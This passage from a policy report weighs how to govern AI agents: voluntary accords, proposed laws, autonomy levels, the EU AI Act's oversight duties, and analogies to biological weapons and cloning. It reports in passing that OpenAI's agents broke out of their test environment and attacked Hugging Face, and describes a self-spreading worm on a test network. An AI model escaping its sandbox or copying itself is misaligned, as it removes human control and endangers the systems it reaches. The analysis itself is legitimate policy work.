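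None of these measures made people supervise agents more closely after release. In August, the month before Amodei's first essay, Anthropic made its automated check the default in Claude Code. The measures also may not slow Anthropic down much. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and a six-week delay is only about 12 percent of a year.

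### Rules without an enforcer

On 29 September, the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, under which they are to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

By then Amodei was asking Congress for compulsory rules that would let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. He argues that a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he compares such rules to the regulation of aircraft and medicines. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. He presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, so the company has not promised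 to continue them if its rivals carry on as before.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before moving to the next level of capability. UA.News reports that OpenAI wants shared rules because careful companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones, like the company in the table that loses $5 million when it alone keeps supervision. OpenAI did not say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

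It would also be hard to check whether companies were complying. OpenAI suggests measuring a model's capability by how well it predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate this score differently, which makes comparisons difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. thezvi welcomes the promise but says the evaluators have received less access than employees have, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

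Competition law is another obstacle. If rival companies agree to slow down, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. The companies may therefore need a new law before they can cooperate voluntarily.

The prospects for such a law in the United States are uncertain. President Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down. So has Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying more easily than small ones.

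Amodei answers that his rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, though he does not say where the line should be. A line high enough to satisfy Sacks would exempt most people who adapt open-weight models, including those who remove the safeguards. To cover these people, the government would have to inspect thousands of small firms and hobbyists.

### Developers that do not slow down

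The companies calling for restraint have only a small lead over other developers. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models in cyber skills by 6 to 10 months, and the gap has narrowed since. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the leading American companies stopped today and other developers continued at the same speed, another developer would probably match their models within a year.

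If the leading developers paused, the others might slow down too, though perhaps not by the same amount, because they often learn from the leaders' published methods or train their models on the output of better ones.

A pause by the leaders alone can also reduce the time defenders have to prepare. Suppose the best private models can find a new kind of security flaw eight months before open-weight models can. Software companies can use those months to find and fix the flaws. If only the leaders pause for six weeks first, defenders have six and a half months instead. But this is a reason against a pause only if the leaders would use their advantage for defence and keep control of their own agents in the meantime.

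Slowing the development of the best models also doesn't stop people from building agents with existing ones. The worm that spread through a test network of 33 machines used an open-weight model from 2025. Even if a company trained no new models for a year, someone else could still release that model with better software around it.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Governments could also restrict a type of agent instead of the pace of development. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argued for this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They were working at Hugging Face at the time, 17 months before OpenAI's agents attacked the company.

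Mitchell and colleagues rank AI systems on five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written. At the third, it also chooses which tools to use and how, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints".

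They then used research papers, product descriptions and industry surveys to compare the benefits and risks of autonomy for 14 values, such as accuracy and privacy. Some benefits increase with autonomy. For example, an accurate agent saves its user more time if it can do more of the work alone. But the risks to safety, security and privacy also increase. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might get around that restriction in a way they did not foresee.

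Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and recommend agents that people keep some control over. Their example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and realised there was no attack.

The example is a very good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but the proposed rule is harder to apply to ordinary software. Claude Code, for example, routinely writes and runs new code. If a sealed test environment counts as a predefined constraint, the rule allows most coding agents, including OpenAI's until they broke out of theirs. If it doesn't count, the rule would forbid one of the most popular uses of AI, and businesses would dispute the claim that this use has no clear benefit.

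The ranking also measures what an agent can do, not whether anybody can stop it. An agent that makes bank transfers overnight using one fixed tool is only at the fourth level, even if nobody is watching, while a coding agent whose user reads and approves every command is at the fifth. A ban on unsupervised agents would address the concern more directly, but it would be harder to enforce, because a firm can easily put an employee in charge of an agent without giving that person time to check its work.

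Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build such agents, but they don't claim that developers will refrain. They also call for reliable ways to override agents and new methods of verifying that agents stay within their limits. Without such methods, a company could not tell whether its rivals were obeying a rule against building these agents.

### Legal duties of human oversight

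Some laws already require human oversight, but mostly of decisions about individual people. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions, such as a refusal of credit.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. Its Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them during use, override their output and stop them, which is close to what this report means by supervision. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the safety of electricity and water supplies. The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026 but has postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses.

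Even then, the Act will leave out much of the work where the pressure to remove supervision is strongest. An agent that writes ordinary business software does not usually count as high-risk under the Act. It also does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and its preamble says components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. Similarly, a 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in autonomous weapons but exempts cyber capabilities.

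A company can also comply with a duty of oversight without gaining much protection. The paid testers who reviewed Claude Code's requests could have stopped every dangerous command but missed most of them. The AI Act requires developers to help overseers remain aware that they may trust a machine too much, but that awareness may not help somebody who has already approved 50 requests that day. A law that required people to review a few important decisions properly would probably do more good than one that required them to approve everything.

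### Biological weapons and human cloning

Countries have sometimes given up dangerous technologies, even when enforcement was weak. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from developing or stockpiling them, though it has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

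The treaty therefore failed to stop a major power from cheating, but most countries still kept to it. One reason is that biological weapons are not very useful to an army. They act slowly, and a contagious disease can spread back to the side that released it. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little by giving up biological ones first. In the table's terms, the temptation to cheat was small for most countries. It is larger for a firm deciding whether to supervise its AI agents, because removing supervision can save money the same week.

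Human cloning also offers little immediate advantage, as Barnett and colleagues point out, and it is technically difficult. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys by the method used for Dolly the sheep. They had obtained two healthy babies from 21 surrogate mothers. Few doctors would try that with women, even where it was legal.

A closer comparison is the restriction on editing human embryos' genes, because someone broke it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a third child followed. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and there was no wave of imitators. One violation did not defeat the restriction, because every further case would have needed another willing doctor, clinic and set of parents.

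A single violation could matter much more with software than with biological weapons. An agent that can copy itself needs no further help from the person who releases it, as long as it finds suitable machines faster than defenders remove it. Even an agent that cannot copy itself is easy for other people to copy once it is published. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and killed nobody.

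Software is easier to control in other ways. A company can log every action its agents take, which gives inspectors far more to examine than they would find in a laboratory that has destroyed its samples. Developers can also correct a fault in a million copies overnight, as long as they still control the copies. Training the most capable models takes large data centres, which are difficult to hide and depend on chips from very few manufacturers. Governments could therefore enforce limits on new frontier models much more easily than limits on what people do with models already on their own computers.
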